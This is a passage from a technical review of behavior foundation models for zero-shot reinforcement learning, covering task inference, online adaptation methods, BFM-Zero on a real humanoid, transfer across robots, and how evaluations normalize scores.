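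Some failures came from the video model, which couldn't produce a walker kicking or a humanoid raising a hand while standing in place. Others came from the image matching, which sometimes matched the background and confused body parts that look alike, such as the walker's head and legs. A user can catch such errors before the agent moves by comparing the generated video with the matched frames. The average in the third step also discards the order of events, so an instruction to sit down and then stand up gives the same vector as one to stand up and then sit down if both videos match the same states.

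### From text to a motion or straight to task vectors

Many humanoid systems put a motion generator in front of the controller. *OMG* (2026), for instance, translates language, audio or human movement into a reference motion that the robot can execute, and a tracking controller follows it. The reference motion preserves the order of events, and the user can inspect it before the robot moves. But the generator only describes poses, so the controller must compute how to reach them.

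A model can also generate the task vector z directly, without an intermediate video or motion. Sikchi and colleagues tried this with a small network that maps the embedding of a text or video to z. On the walker, the win rate fell from 91% to 66%, and the user could no longer check the video.

That network produced one vector per sentence. *Plan, Don't Pose* (2026) instead generates a sequence of task vectors for a pretrained forward-backward model, on the grounds that a single vector is too limited for instructions with several phases. The method first learns to compress such sequences into a short code aligned with language. A flow model, which gradually turns random noise into a sample, then generates a code from the text. This code is decoded into task vectors, which the policy carries out in order. *CrossBFM* also trained a flow model to generate task vectors, for behaviors such as walking,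 running and dancing.

A generator that outputs task vectors only works with the model it was built for. If a developer retrains F and B, the new task vectors have no relation to the old ones, so the generator has to be retrained too. A motion generator doesn't need retraining when the controller changes, as long as the new controller can track its poses. For both designs, natural-looking movement is weak evidence that the agent followed the instruction, and *Benchmarking Behavioral Steerability in Behavior Foundation Models* (2026) scores naturalness and instruction-following separately.

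### Objectives that no single reward expresses

All the methods so far produce a policy that maximizes some reward. For any reward, at least one of the best policies is deterministic, because total reward is linear in how often the agent visits each state. Mixing equally good actions therefore gains nothing over picking one. When the objective depends on the whole distribution of visits, as in covering a room evenly or imitating someone who turns left half the time and right half the time, a policy that mixes actions can do better than any deterministic one. A standard forward-backward agent may not contain such a policy.

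*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* adds random policies to the family. During training, each policy earns a bonus for the entropy, or randomness, of its actions. An extra critic Q_H predicts the future bonus, and the policy favors actions with a high value of

$$F(s,a,z)\cdot z+\left(1-\|z\|\right)Q_H(s,a,z)$$

Task vectors now have lengths between 0 and 1, and the length controls how random the policy is. The policy is almost deterministic near length 1, where only the reward counts, and uniformly random over actions at z = 0, where only the bonus counts. This handles the earlier example of using two actions equally often.

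If F, B and the policies satisfy the modified conditions exactly, the family contains a policy arbitrarily close to the best one for any differentiable objective of the visits. The theorem gives no method for finding that policy, and no simple average of B gives its task vector. The program therefore samples 1,024 task vectors, predicts the visits for each, computes the objective and keeps the vector that scores best. It can predict visits by reweighting the data with F·B, but these weights are often inaccurate. A separate generative model of future states works better but increases the compute needed for training.

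A test in a simple environment, where the agent picks a point in a square and stays there, shows that both parts matter. All scores are averages over three training runs.

| Objective | Standard agent with visit model | Soft agent with F·B | Soft agent with visit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Imitating a random agent | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Spreading visits evenly | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
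| Reward under a constraint | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Average of all seven objectives | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

The constrained result varied widely between runs.

On the walker, cheetah, quadruped and maze, the soft agent spread its visits more evenly on average. It also imitated experts much better as measured by the KL divergence between the agent's and the expert's distributions of states and actions. For a noisy quadruped expert, this divergence fell from 9.9 to 0.8. For states alone, it fell only from 5.4 to 4.6, and for the walker it barely changed. The divergence over states and actions also fell from 9.9 to 0.8 when the quadruped expert was deterministic and randomness wasn't needed. KL divergence is probably very large when a nearly deterministic policy slightly misses the expert's actions, so the larger drops overstate how much the behavior improved.

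Adding randomness did not make the agent worse at ordinary tasks. With long task vectors, its returns matched the standard method's, and exceeded them on the quadruped. But the policy in these experiments draws its actions from a single bell curve, so it can't represent several separate good actions, as BREEZE's diffusion policy can.

### Choosing an input

The table compares the inputs by what the user has to supply and what can go wrong.

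| Input | What it requires | What it leaves unspecified | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal state | One full state, including velocities | The route, and which parts of the state matter | The agent passes through the goal or holds a similar pose |
| Demonstration, averaged | The states of one or more recordings | Order and timing | The agent stays in the most common state |
| Demonstration, moving window | One recording in order | What to do after a stumble or after the end | The agent falls behind and drifts away |
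| Comparisons | Hundreds or thousands of judged pairs | Which part of a segment decided the choice | Harmless states share the blame, and rarely recorded places get no signal |
| Sentence, through a video | A video model and images of recorded states | Order, and any detail the sentence omits | The video is wrong, or its frames match the wrong states |
| Distribution of visits | A formula for the objective, a soft agent and a good model of visits | The order of the visits | The search picks a policy whose visits the model predicted badly |

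## Learning the task by acting, and improving the first policy

Goals, demonstrations, comparisons and sentences all give the agent its task before it acts, but this isn't always possible. For example, a person may want to rate a robot's behavior while watching it, or the pretraining data may be private, so the user has no states to label. In other cases the user has a task vector, but the policy it selects isn't good enough. Either way, the agent can use the rewards from its own attempts to find a better task vector or retrain its networks.

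### Finding the reward's weights by acting

*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) introduces OpTI-BFM, a method for rewards that the agent can observe only by acting. If the reward is roughly a weighted sum of d known features, the agent only has to find their weights. For a forward-backward agent, the features are φ(s) = C⁻¹B(s), where C = E[BBᵀ] over the training data, and the weights are the task vector z_r. F predicts the discounted sum of these features. The agent needs C from pretraining but no stored data.

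At every time step, the agent does the following:

1. It fits the weights to all the rewards observed so far, using least squares with a small penalty λ on long vectors:

$$\hat z=V^{-1}\sum_i \varphi(s_i)\,r_i,\qquad V=\lambda I+\sum_i \varphi(s_i)\varphi(s_i)^\top$$

2. It forms a confidence region around ẑ, which contains the weights that are still plausible. The region is narrow in directions that the agent has observed often, and a number β sets its overall size.
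3. It looks for the task vector with the highest value under the most favorable weights in the region. With F(s,z) for the forward vector of the action that the policy takes in s, this optimistic value is

$$F(s,z)\cdot\hat z+\beta\sqrt{F(s,z)^\top V^{-1}F(s,z)}$$

4. It takes one action with the policy for that vector, observes the reward and repeats the process.

The first term of the optimistic value favors policies that look good so far, and the second favors policies that lead to poorly known features.

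In the three-state environment, suppose the features only indicate the current state, so the weights are the rewards of A, B and C. These rewards are 0, −3 and 1, but the agent doesn't know them. Let λ and β both be 1. The agent has spent eight steps in A and received no reward. The table shows the optimistic value of three plans at this point, and again after the agent has also spent one step in B and nine in C.

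| Plan from A | Discounted visits to A, B, C | Optimistic value at first | Optimistic value later | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 2, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Move to B and stay | 0, 2, 0 | 2.00 | −1.59 | −6 |
| Move through B to C | 0, 1, 1 | 1.41 | 0.17 | −2 |

The agent first moves to B because it knows nothing about B. After it receives the reward of −3, staying in B has an optimistic value of −1.59, while moving to the unknown C has a value of 2, so it moves to C. When the next episode starts in A, the agent correctly stays there.

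An exact search over task vectors is too slow for a real agent, so OpTI-BFM tests 128 candidates per step. This takes 3.6 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, compared with 0.8 milliseconds for running the policy alone.

### The guarantee and the number of episodes

Choosing task vectors in this way is a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options whose returns are unknown. Rupf and colleagues use results about bandits to bound the regret, the total return the agent loses over n episodes compared with using z_r from the start. The expected regret grows no faster than d√n, apart from logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of episodes therefore roughly halves the bound on the average regret per episode.

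The proof applies to a version that changes its task vector only between episodes. It also assumes that F and the policies are perfect and that the reward is an exact weighted sum of the features plus random noise. If these assumptions fail even slightly, the bound gains terms that grow at least as fast as n, so the average loss may never reach zero. Even an agent with no regret would only match the policy for z_r. In the experiments, that policy is the least-squares policy, which may not be the best one the agent has.

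The bound is too loose to predict performance over a few episodes, so the experiments are more informative. On 12 tasks with a walker, a cheetah and a quadruped, OpTI-BFM took no more than five episodes, or 5,000 steps, to match the policy computed from 50,000 labelled states. The version covered by the proof learned more slowly.

Rating 5,000 separate steps is still too much work for most people. A variant requests a reward only when labeling the current state would shrink the confidence region enough. On the easier tasks, this cut the number of labels at least tenfold without lowering performance, although the agent needed more episodes to collect the same number of labels.

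A person's wishes may also change during use. OpTI-BFM can adapt by giving old observations less weight. In one test, a walker's target speed began to change after 10,000 steps. The agent struggled to adapt when all observations had equal weight, and followed the target more closely when the weights decayed with age. When the weights decayed too fast, the agent stayed uncertain and could settle on poor behavior.

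*Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, from June 2026, also treats the problem as a bandit and arrives at almost the same selection rule, without citing OpTI-BFM. It considers regret per step instead of per episode, but leaves a full bound to future work. Its only test environment is a 9×9 gridworld, where an agent with nine features could follow the best policy after observing about 100 to 150 rewards. That is more than the 81 labels needed to cover every cell, if labelling them in advance were possible.

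The gridworld experiments show how the features limit exploration. When the features only marked which region of the grid the agent was in, the agent covered the regions efficiently but had no reason to visit their far corners. This saves time, since the agent couldn't distinguish the corners, but the agent can miss a reward that is only in one of them.

### ReLA and LoLA

In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) asked whether pretrained agents contain better policies than the ones that task inference selects. They developed two methods that use new episodes to improve the usual task vector z_r while keeping the pretrained networks frozen.

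ReLA, short for residual latent adaptation, corrects for the part of the reward that the features can't express. For the projected reward r_B, the Q-function of any policy splits into two terms:

$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a)=F(s,a,z)\cdot z_r+Q_{r-r_B}^{\pi_z}(s,a)$$

F already predicts the value of the projected reward, so ReLA trains a residual critic to predict the value of the remainder. ReLA then adjusts z by gradient ascent on the sum of the two predictions. The critic has only two layers of 64 units because it should only have to make a correction. In practice, the program fixes the first term at F(s,a,z_r)·z_r, so the critic must also account for the change in policy as z moves away from z_r.

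LoLA, short for lookahead latent adaptation, doesn't train a critic. It samples several task vectors near the current one, runs each policy for n steps from the same state and computes the score

$$\text{score}(z)=r(s_1)+\gamma\, r(s_2)+\dots+\gamma^{n-1} r(s_n)+\gamma^n\, F(s_n,z)\cdot z_r$$

The first n terms are the discounted rewards the policy earned, and the last term is the pretrained estimate of what it would earn afterwards. LoLA then moves the current vector towards samples that scored better than the others. At γ = 0.98, the pretrained estimate has a weight of 0.13 after 100 steps and 0.006 after 250, so it usually has little effect.

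Starting every run from the same state makes the scores comparable, but it requires resetting the environment to states from earlier episodes. Such resets are easy in a simulator but rarely possible on a physical robot. When Rupf and colleagues ran LoLA without these resets or a good starting vector, it learned more slowly than OpTI-BFM.

Sikchi and colleagues tested both methods on 19 tasks with a point mass, a cheetah, a walker and a quadruped, and on Meta Motivo's 45 humanoid rewards. Over 300 episodes, returns rose by 10 to 30% for the simple bodies and by 40 to 50% for the humanoid. LoLA improved returns by about 10% and 40%, respectively, in 20 episodes. For comparison, BLS improved on Meta Motivo's published inference method by about 14% without any new episodes.

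On the simple bodies, ReLA's performance dropped before it improved. Most of this drop came from the point mass, where Sikchi and colleagues suspect that the agent explored too little. A critic that learns only from new episodes is also unreliable at first, and ReLA quickly moved z far from its starting point. LoLA stayed closer to z_r and improved steadily on average. On the humanoid, neither method caused a drop.

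They also investigated why the first policy falls short. Using only recorded data, they searched over z for the projected reward and found somewhat better policies, so pretraining had not made each policy optimal for its own reward. Searching with the true reward gave larger gains, so errors in both the policies and the projected reward contribute to the shortfall.

### Why the gains disappeared on OGBench

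In October 2026, Tu and colleagues tested ReLA and LoLA on OGBench's maze and object-manipulation tasks and found no average gain from either. Each method had 20 reward-labeled episodes per task. The table shows success rates for three of the five kinds of features they tried, and the average over all five.

| Features | Unadapted policy | ReLA | LoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward | 40.8% | 38.8% | 41.6% |
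| TD-JEPA | 32.6% | 12.8% | 32.0% |
| HILP | 31.1% | 23.7% | 29.1% |
| Average of all five | 28.7% | 20.8% | 27.7% |

The small number of episodes probably explains much of ReLA's result, because training may have ended during its initial drop in performance. It can't explain LoLA's result, since LoLA had already improved within 20 episodes in the earlier tests.

Sparse rewards are a more likely reason for LoLA's failure. A walker's reward changes gradually with its speed, so two slightly different policies get different scores. In OGBench, the reward depends only on reaching the goal, so if no sampled policy reaches it within n steps, they all earn the same reward and their scores differ only in the estimate F·z_r. That estimate is based on the projected reward, which causes some of the errors LoLA is supposed to correct.

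Sparse rewards are only part of ReLA's problem. In the large maze, the unadapted agent with forward-backward features reached the goal 52.4% of the time, so the critic should have had successes to learn from, but ReLA still reduced the rate to 39.7%. With TD-JEPA features, ReLA reduced it from 50.7% to zero. On a long route, an agent with an unreliable critic can go wrong at many points. ReLA did help on two object tasks where the forward-backward agent rarely succeeded before adaptation, raising success from 7.6% to 15.2% in a scene with several objects and from 5.7% to 15.3% on a 3×3 puzzle.

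Settings may also partly explain the studies' different results. Sikchi and colleagues chose the settings that worked best on their test tasks, whereas Tu and colleagues don't report their settings for ReLA and LoLA, or whether LoLA could reset the environment. The two studies don't contradict each other, but the large gains on locomotion are poor evidence that either method will help with a sparse goal.

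Twenty episodes are also too few to detect a small improvement, because the measured success rate of a policy that succeeds 40% of the time has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. For sparse tasks with labelled states, BLS is the better first step, since it averaged 35.1% in the same comparison without acting.

If the agent can't get labels in advance, it has to search for the reward. Rupf and colleagues tested OpTI-BFM with a quadruped in OGBench's medium maze. The agent explored the whole maze before settling at the goal, and it nearly matched the least-squares policy within a few episodes. However, Rupf and colleagues had made the task easier to learn by enlarging the goal area and letting the agent keep earning rewards after reaching it.

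### Updating the whole network

A search over z can only select policies that the agent already has. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the features don't distinguish B from C. If the reward is +1 in B and −1 in C, ReLA's critic could learn that staying in B is better than moving on, but no task vector would make the policy favor staying. Fixing this requires changing the policy network itself.

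The usual approach is to continue training the zero-shot policy on the new reward with TD3, updating all its weights. Sikchi and colleagues found that this caused a much larger initial drop in performance than ReLA did. On the humanoid, the agent lost its useful behavior after a few steps and didn't recover quickly.

Other experiments went better. Zheng and colleagues report that one-step FB policies are an efficient starting point for fine-tuning with standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Bagatella and colleagues fine-tuned agents that learn from images on the tasks where the zero-shot policy was furthest behind. These agents learned much faster than agents trained from scratch and reached TD3's final performance. The image encoder could often stay frozen, which leaves fewer weights to update.

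The data used for fine-tuning may explain part of this difference. Sikchi and colleagues trained a new critic using only new episodes. Bagatella and colleagues kept the pretrained critic and, when training online, mixed new experience with recorded transitions that had reward labels. Keeping the pretrained critic may not have helped. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) found that for conventional agents on six tasks, pretraining the critic helped little or not at all and sometimes made learning worse.

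*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces fine-tuning failures in conventional agents to rapidly growing prediction errors on the old data and to diverging Q-values. A builder who sees either during fine-tuning should stop and return to an earlier checkpoint.

Searching over z doesn't affect the agent's other tasks, and it requires storing only one vector per task, which is 256 numbers for Meta Motivo. Fine-tuning changes weights that all tasks share. None of these fine-tuning experiments measured performance on the other tasks, but it would probably drop, because nothing in the new reward preserves it. F would also become inaccurate, since it would still describe the old policies. It is therefore safer to fine-tune a copy and keep the original for everything else.

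This is worth doing when the task is important, searching over z no longer helps, and the agent can practice in simulation, where a temporary drop in performance does no harm. If many tasks need their own copy, the builder must again train one network per task, though each may need less experience than a new agent would.

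## Moving the method onto physical robots

Meta Motivo's body exists only in a simulator, where the agent can read every position and velocity exactly. A real robot's sensors measure much less. The Unitree G1 humanoid measures its joint angles and speeds, its rotation speed and the direction of gravity, but not its forward speed or the height of its pelvis. Its motors and the floor also behave differently from their simulated versions. A real robot can also break if it drives a joint into its stop, or hurt somebody if it flails.

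### How BFM-Zero prepares for the robot

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Meta built BFM-Zero for the G1 by adapting FB-CPR, the method used to train Meta Motivo, to these conditions. To their knowledge, it was the first model of this kind to run on a real humanoid. Hu and colleagues describe their work on a quadruped as the second use of forward-backward representations on real robots, and the first without recorded motion.

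The motion data for *BFM-Zero* come from LAFAN1, a set of 40 recordings that last several minutes each. A program first adapts the human movements to the robot's proportions and joints. The recordings total about 2.4 hours, compared with 29 for Meta Motivo. The agent partly makes up for the smaller dataset by practicing in simulation, where 1,024 robots run in parallel for 192 million steps, or about 1,070 hours of movement.

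As in the quadruped experiments, each simulated robot has slightly different physics. The program varies the masses of body parts by up to 5%, shifts the center of mass by up to 2 centimeters, changes the friction and the joints' zero positions, adds sensor noise, and randomly pushes the robot.

At each step, the actor receives only the 64 numbers the robot can measure, along with its last four readings and actions. This history can reveal things that a single reading can't. For example, if the legs respond more slowly than usual to the same command, the robot may be carrying something. F and the other critics also receive the simulator's full state, another 463 numbers that include height and velocity. These make their predictions more accurate, and the robot doesn't need them because it runs only the actor. B needs the full state too, which is available for the recorded or simulated states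 it processes.

Finally, an extra critic Q_R predicts the discounted sum of six penalties. They apply to joints near their limits, rolled ankles, sliding feet, tilted feet, contact between body parts and abrupt changes of action. The actor maximizes

$$F\cdot z+0.05\,Q_D+0.02\,Q_R$$

where Q_D is the critic that favors human-like motion, as in FB-CPR.

### Scores in simulation

The developers compared BFM-Zero with an idealized agent that sees the full state and trains and acts in a simulator with fixed physics. The table shows the average return on 24 rewards, out of a possible 500, and the errors in tracking motions and reaching goal poses. Each error is the length of the vector of 29 joint errors, in radians. If every joint is off by the same amount, an error of 1.10 is about 12 degrees per joint.

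| Agent and test | Motion error | Return on rewards | Pose error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealized agent, fixed physics | 1.07 | 299 | 1.03 |
| BFM-Zero, varied physics | 1.10 | 222 | 1.14 |
| BFM-Zero, a second simulator | 1.08 | 207 | 1.10 |

Motion tracking barely got worse, but the return on reward tasks fell by 26%. Part of the drop came from task inference, which computes z from a random sample of stored states. With the reward for standing still, a few of these samples produced very poor policies. The developers suspect that varied physics makes the stored states noisier. The comparison changes the agent's inputs and the physics together, so it can't separate their effects.

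Labeling states from the human recordings gave higher returns on average than labeling states from the agent's own experience, especially for walking. The agent's own experience worked better for turning on the spot, crouching and walking low. A user who gets a poor policy from one source can try the other before concluding that the problem is in the agent.

In a separate test, the return rose from 214 with 32 dimensions to 307 with 512, then fell to 252 with 1,024, although motion tracking kept improving. With a search over z, the 1,024-dimensional agent at least matched smaller ones on tasks where it had struggled. It had therefore learned better policies than the formula for z selected, much as Tu and colleagues found with least squares.

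The scores in simulation did not show that the penalties were needed on the real robot. Removing the penalties hardly changed those scores and even improved some, but the agent without them was highly unstable on the real robot. It placed its feet less precisely and used large control inputs that the simulator doesn't model accurately.

### What the robot did on film and what was measured

All the robot demonstrations used a single model. The G1 followed dances, boxing moves and several styles of walking, including motions estimated from ordinary video. Given a series of goal poses, it moved smoothly from each to the next, and when a pose was impossible it settled into a similar one. Reward prompts made it walk in different directions, turn, sit, crouch and hold its wrists at chosen heights. Adding an arm reward to a walking reward made it do both.

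The researchers also pushed the robot, kicked it and dragged it to the ground. After a hard shove it ran a few steps and slowed down, and after a fall it stood up and returned to its pose. Team member Tonghe Zhang says this matters because other humanoids "panic and flail violently" when they lose their balance, which endangers people nearby (Lindahl, 2025, *CMU, Meta Develop New Framework That Allows Humanoids To Learn Independently*).

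These videos are good evidence that the robot can do these things, but they don't show how often it succeeds. The developers call this part of their evaluation qualitative and report no success rates for pushes, poses or reward prompts on the robot.

*BFM-Zero* measured tracking error on six motions. The average was 1.14 on the robot and 0.80 in the simulator with varied physics, so the robot's error was 42% higher. The gap was only 8% for one of the dances but 63% for fast walking. The paper calls the real error "slightly larger" and puts the difference at 0.0117 radians per joint, which seems to be a mistake. It divides the difference by 29, the number of joints, but the error is the length of a vector, so the divisor should be √29 if the joints share the error equally. The extra error is then about 0.06 radians, or 3.6 degrees, per joint. Some of it probably comes from the robot's starting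 pose, which didn't match the recording.

In simulation, tracking performance also declined the least, and performance on reward-based tasks declined the most. Performance on reward-based tasks has not been measured on the robot.

### Adapting to a load

When the researchers attached 4 kilograms to the robot's torso and had it try to stand on one leg, it lost its balance and hit something within 5 seconds. They then searched for a better task vector in simulation, starting from the original and rewarding the agent for keeping its right foot more than 15 centimeters off the ground without unwanted contacts. With the new vector, the real robot balanced for over 15 seconds. The search took less than two minutes, according to the *BFM-Zero* project page.

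For a leap on a floor with altered friction, they searched over a sequence of task vectors and reduced the tracking error by about 29%. In both cases the networks stayed frozen. But the search works only if the simulator reproduces the change, so someone must first notice and model the load or the change in friction.

### Penalties and the claim of reward-free pretraining

The claim that training uses no task-related reward is accurate, since none of the six penalties is specific to a task such as walking or raising an arm. But it is a weaker claim than "reward-free", because people chose the penalties and their weights in advance, and the policy for every task vector balances the user's reward against them.

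The user can't remove these penalties after training. Someone who wants the robot to clap, or to slide its feet along an icy path, is working against penalties that don't appear in the reward they wrote. Users can correct a mistaken task reward after training, but correcting a mistaken penalty requires retraining, as it would for a conventional agent. The penalties are still hard to give up, given what happened on the robot without them.

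Reward prompts can need similar help. The *BFM-Zero* project page shows simple formulas, such as a head height of 1.2 meters and a forward speed of 0.7 meters per second, but according to a note there, the actual prompts also contain soft constraints and regularization terms.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved further from reward-free training in *P-BFM*. Their G1 controller uses a depth camera to cross uneven terrain. With the usual objectives, the robot could drift off its heading or step in place in front of an obstacle, because unsupervised training gives only weak guidance on where the whole body should go. They added two critics that reward the agent for matching the heading and horizontal velocity of a reference motion. These rewards cover part of a task, and the robot now takes heading and speed as separate commands alongside z.

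### Carrying task vectors to other robots

Training a new forward-backward model for each robot takes more than 100 GPU-hours and produces task vectors that are incompatible between robots. *CrossBFM* keeps the G1's task vectors and trains other humanoids to use them.

The method adapts the same human recordings to each robot, frame by frame, so that every pose of a new robot has a matching pose of the G1. The G1's B gives the task vector for the matching pose, and an encoder network learns to predict this vector from the new robot's body state. One encoder serves all the robots, with a marker for joints that a robot lacks. It trains in under an hour on one consumer GPU. Training a policy that follows motions given as task vectors then takes about ten more hours for each robot.

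That policy learns from an explicit tracking reward, and the new robot has no F. The policy isn't trained to maximize F·z, so the guarantee of optimality doesn't carry over, even in principle. A reward prompt selects an average of well-rewarded poses, and the policy then tries to move accordingly.

This worked moderately well. The average return over 41 rewards and three robots was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. With task vectors computed from the G1's own states, the average was 0.18, since the best poses for the G1 may be out of reach for another body. The program also converts heights in the reward. For example, a wrist height of 1 meter, which is near the top of the G1's range in the recordings, becomes 1.16 meters for the M3 robot and 0.82 meters for the smaller T1. Even with this conversion, the T1's return was only 0.26.

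The encoder can also work with a robot it wasn't trained on, if it was trained on a similar one. The next table shows how much of the tracking benefit remained when the encoder was trained on only two of the three robots. A score of 0% means the encoder did no better than random task vectors, and 100% means it matched an encoder trained on all three.

| Robot left out | Benefit that remained |
|---|---|
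| M3 | 89% |
| N1 | 56% |
| T1 | 13% |

On the real M3, joint error was about 9% higher than in simulation for motions and 14% higher for poses. These are rough estimates, based on only five recordings and nine poses. The real robot's average return on three reward tasks was 0.56, compared with a reported 0.51 in simulation. But the simulated figure matches the average over all 41 tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that the real robot did better.

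### Rewards about objects

Like Meta Motivo's, the G1 controller's B receives only the state of the robot's own body. Suppose a user wants a door open and somehow has labelled states that include the door. Writing x for the body state and r̄(x) for the average reward among states with that body state, the usual formula becomes

$$z_r=\mathbb{E}\left[r\,B(x)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\bar r(x)\,B(x)\right]$$

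The door's position no longer appears in r̄. If that position is independent of the robot's pose, r̄ is constant, and z is the same as for a reward that is equal in every state. More labels or a better inference method can't fix this. The problem is worse in practice because the training data contain no doors to label.

For the simulated search in *Latent Jacobian Steer*, the user describes a task as a sequence of physical effects, such as gripping a cube, lifting it, carrying it to a door, pressing the handle with it and pushing the door open. Each effect has a score and a test for completion. The search then does the following:

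1. It computes the matrix J, which describes how the policy's 29 joint targets respond to small changes in the 256 numbers of z.
2. It samples changes Δu to the joint targets and converts each into a change of task vector:

$$\Delta z=J^\top\left(JJ^\top+\lambda^2 I\right)^{-1}\Delta u$$

3. It simulates the policy for 0.8 seconds with each new vector, scores the results and samples again around the best ones, for 1,024 candidates in total.
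4. It runs the best vector for 0.4 seconds and starts again from there.

The conversion matters because the policy responds strongly to some changes in z and barely to others, so random changes to z mostly move the joints in the same few ways. The formula evens out these responses, while λ prevents huge changes to z in directions where the policy hardly responds. A search along the same directions completed 20 of 30 runs with the rescaling and 9 without it.

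The table compares the method with searching over z directly and with adding corrections to the policy's joint targets. Each cell gives the number of completed runs out of ten, first for a single search and then for a version with retries that also tests candidates under varied physics.

| Search | Cross a hurdle | Lift a shutter and pass under it | Open a door with a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Jacobian Steer | 3 / 10 | 7 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
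| Task vector directly | 1 / 6 | 0 / 6 | 6 / 10 |
| Corrections to joint targets | 3 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 |

BFM-Zero never trained with objects, so these results suggest that it already had much of the necessary coordination but that its users had no way to elicit it. Direct corrections could put the hands in the right place but upset the robot's balance. In that search's best attempt at the shutter, the robot got through by crawling on its torso and did not stand back up.

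None of this is zero-shot, since the search needs the exact positions of all objects and a simulator that can return to saved states, and most successful single searches took one to three minutes. But its output can serve as a demonstration for training a new policy. A policy trained on one search result got a simulated robot onto a 0.75-meter table in 96% of trials with varied tables and physics, though it has not yet run on a real robot.

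The more direct solution is to include the object in B's input. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-BFM*, give F and B a box's position and velocity and its contact with the robot's hands, and add recordings of people handling boxes to the training data. A user can then write rewards about the box, one for each phase of the task, such as grasping, carrying and putting down. The agent succeeded at carrying in 94.3% of trials. When the robot fell along the way, it still succeeded in 89.3%, compared with 1.3% for a planning-based method. A real G1 also carried, pushed and kicked boxes. *Action-Aligned Latent Planning for Versatile Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) instead trains object skills separately and translates them into the task vectors of a frozen model. With either method, the builder has to choose which objects to include before training, so an agent trained with boxes can't accept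 a reward about a door.

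## Measuring the shortfall against agents trained on the task

Suppose a zero-shot agent earns a return of 560 out of a possible 1,000. This may be a poor result or close to the best that any agent could learn from the same data. To find out, an evaluator trains a second agent directly on the task's reward and divides the zero-shot agent's score by the second agent's. This ratio, called the normalized score, depends heavily on how the evaluator trains the second agent.

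### Choosing the reference agent

The fairest reference is an agent trained on the same recorded transitions with the task's rewards added, which Touati and colleagues include in their definition of zero-shot reinforcement learning. Both agents learn about the environment from the same data, so the gap between them measures the performance lost by preparing for every task instead of one. Comparison with an online reference, which collects its own data while it learns the task, shows how much performance a user gives up by not training a specialist in a simulator.

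In the example, suppose five offline runs of the reference agent earn 600, 650, 700, 750 and 800, and an online agent earns 900. The zero-shot agent's 560 then gives four different percentages.

| Divide by | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline agent, average of five runs | 700 | 80% |
| Offline agent, best of five runs | 800 | 70% |
| Online agent | 900 | 62% |
| Highest possible return | 1,000 | 56% |

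Picking the best run for the zero-shot agent instead makes the shortfall look smaller. Tu and colleagues tested the five released Meta Motivo base models, which differ only in their random seed. With the published inference method, the models' normalized returns ranged from 57.5% to 67.7% and averaged 61.3%, so a single trained model could score anywhere in that range.

The percentage also depends on the reference's learning algorithm. The agent in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models* that scored 720 on nine locomotion datasets reached 104% of one strong offline method's score and 96% of another's. A high percentage may just mean the reference is weak. Jeen and colleagues' value-conservative agent beat its directly trained reference by 20% but earned only 148 out of 1,000.

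### The first systematic test

Touati and colleagues compared the forward-backward method with ten versions of successor features, each with a different way of choosing the basic features. They used 13 tasks, four each for a walker, a cheetah and a quadruped, plus one maze task averaged over 20 goals. The data came from three exploration algorithms, RND, APS and Proto. One method could train only on data it had collected itself, which left 403 combinations of method, task and dataset, each run with ten random seeds.

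The reference was TD3, trained offline on the same dataset with the task's rewards. Touati and colleagues divided each score by TD3's, averaged the results within each environment, and then averaged across the four environments. The maze therefore counts as much as all four walker tasks together.

By this measure, the forward-backward method reached 81% of the reference on average and 85% on the RND data. Laplacian features came second with 74%. No other method did consistently well. Contrastive features, which place states from the same stretch of a recording close together, scored 736 in the maze with RND data but 12 with APS data and 19 with Proto data.

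The returns behind these percentages are less impressive. The next table shows them averaged over tasks and datasets, again out of 1,000. The last column uses the outputs of an untrained network as features.

| Environment | Forward-backward | Laplacian features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 640 | 594 | 225 |
| Cheetah | 533 | 419 | 311 |
| Quadruped | 506 | 449 | 534 |
| Maze | 482 | 570 | 16 |

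The forward-backward column averages 540, so the agents that reached 81% of the offline TD3 reference earned only 54% of the highest possible return. The TD3 agents must also have fallen well short of the maximum.

Random features did at least as well as forward-backward features on the quadruped with every dataset, so a good quadruped score is poor evidence that a method has learned useful features. The maze and the walker are much better tests.

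The quadruped results also show how a weak reference distorts the average. With Proto data, TD3 did badly on all four quadruped tasks, so dividing by its low scores inflated the other methods' relative scores. Features from a model that predicts the next state rose sharply in the Proto ranking, although their quadruped return was only 280. Touati and colleagues point out this problem.

The data only partly explain the low returns. Zheng and colleagues also trained agents on quadruped data from Proto in the BREEZE experiments. Their standard forward-backward agent scored 222, the same as in the earlier test, but BREEZE scored 389. Offline TD3 is a natural reference, but another method could get higher returns from the same dataset.

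All four environments were deterministic, meaning an action in a given state always has the same outcome, and Touati and colleagues warn that the conclusions may differ when outcomes are random. They also used the RND data when hand-tuning on the walker, which may have raised the 85% slightly, though they avoided tuning each method separately.

### Success rates on OGBench

The tasks in OGBench are harder, and an agent either succeeds or fails. In the mazes, a four-legged robot must reach a goal. In the other tasks, a robot arm moves cubes, handles several objects in a scene or solves a button puzzle. In 2026, Tu and colleagues reported these success rates for forward-backward agents with least-squares inference. Each row covers five tasks.

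| Task group | Body and object state | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 77.5% | 96.7% |
| Large maze | 52.4% | 80.0% |
| Medium maze, separate recordings | 69.9% | 80.1% |
| Large maze, separate recordings | 51.5% | 10.5% |
| Medium maze, exploratory data | 50.3% | 0.1% |
| One cube | 50.4% | 47.9% |
| Two cubes | 1.9% | 0.9% |
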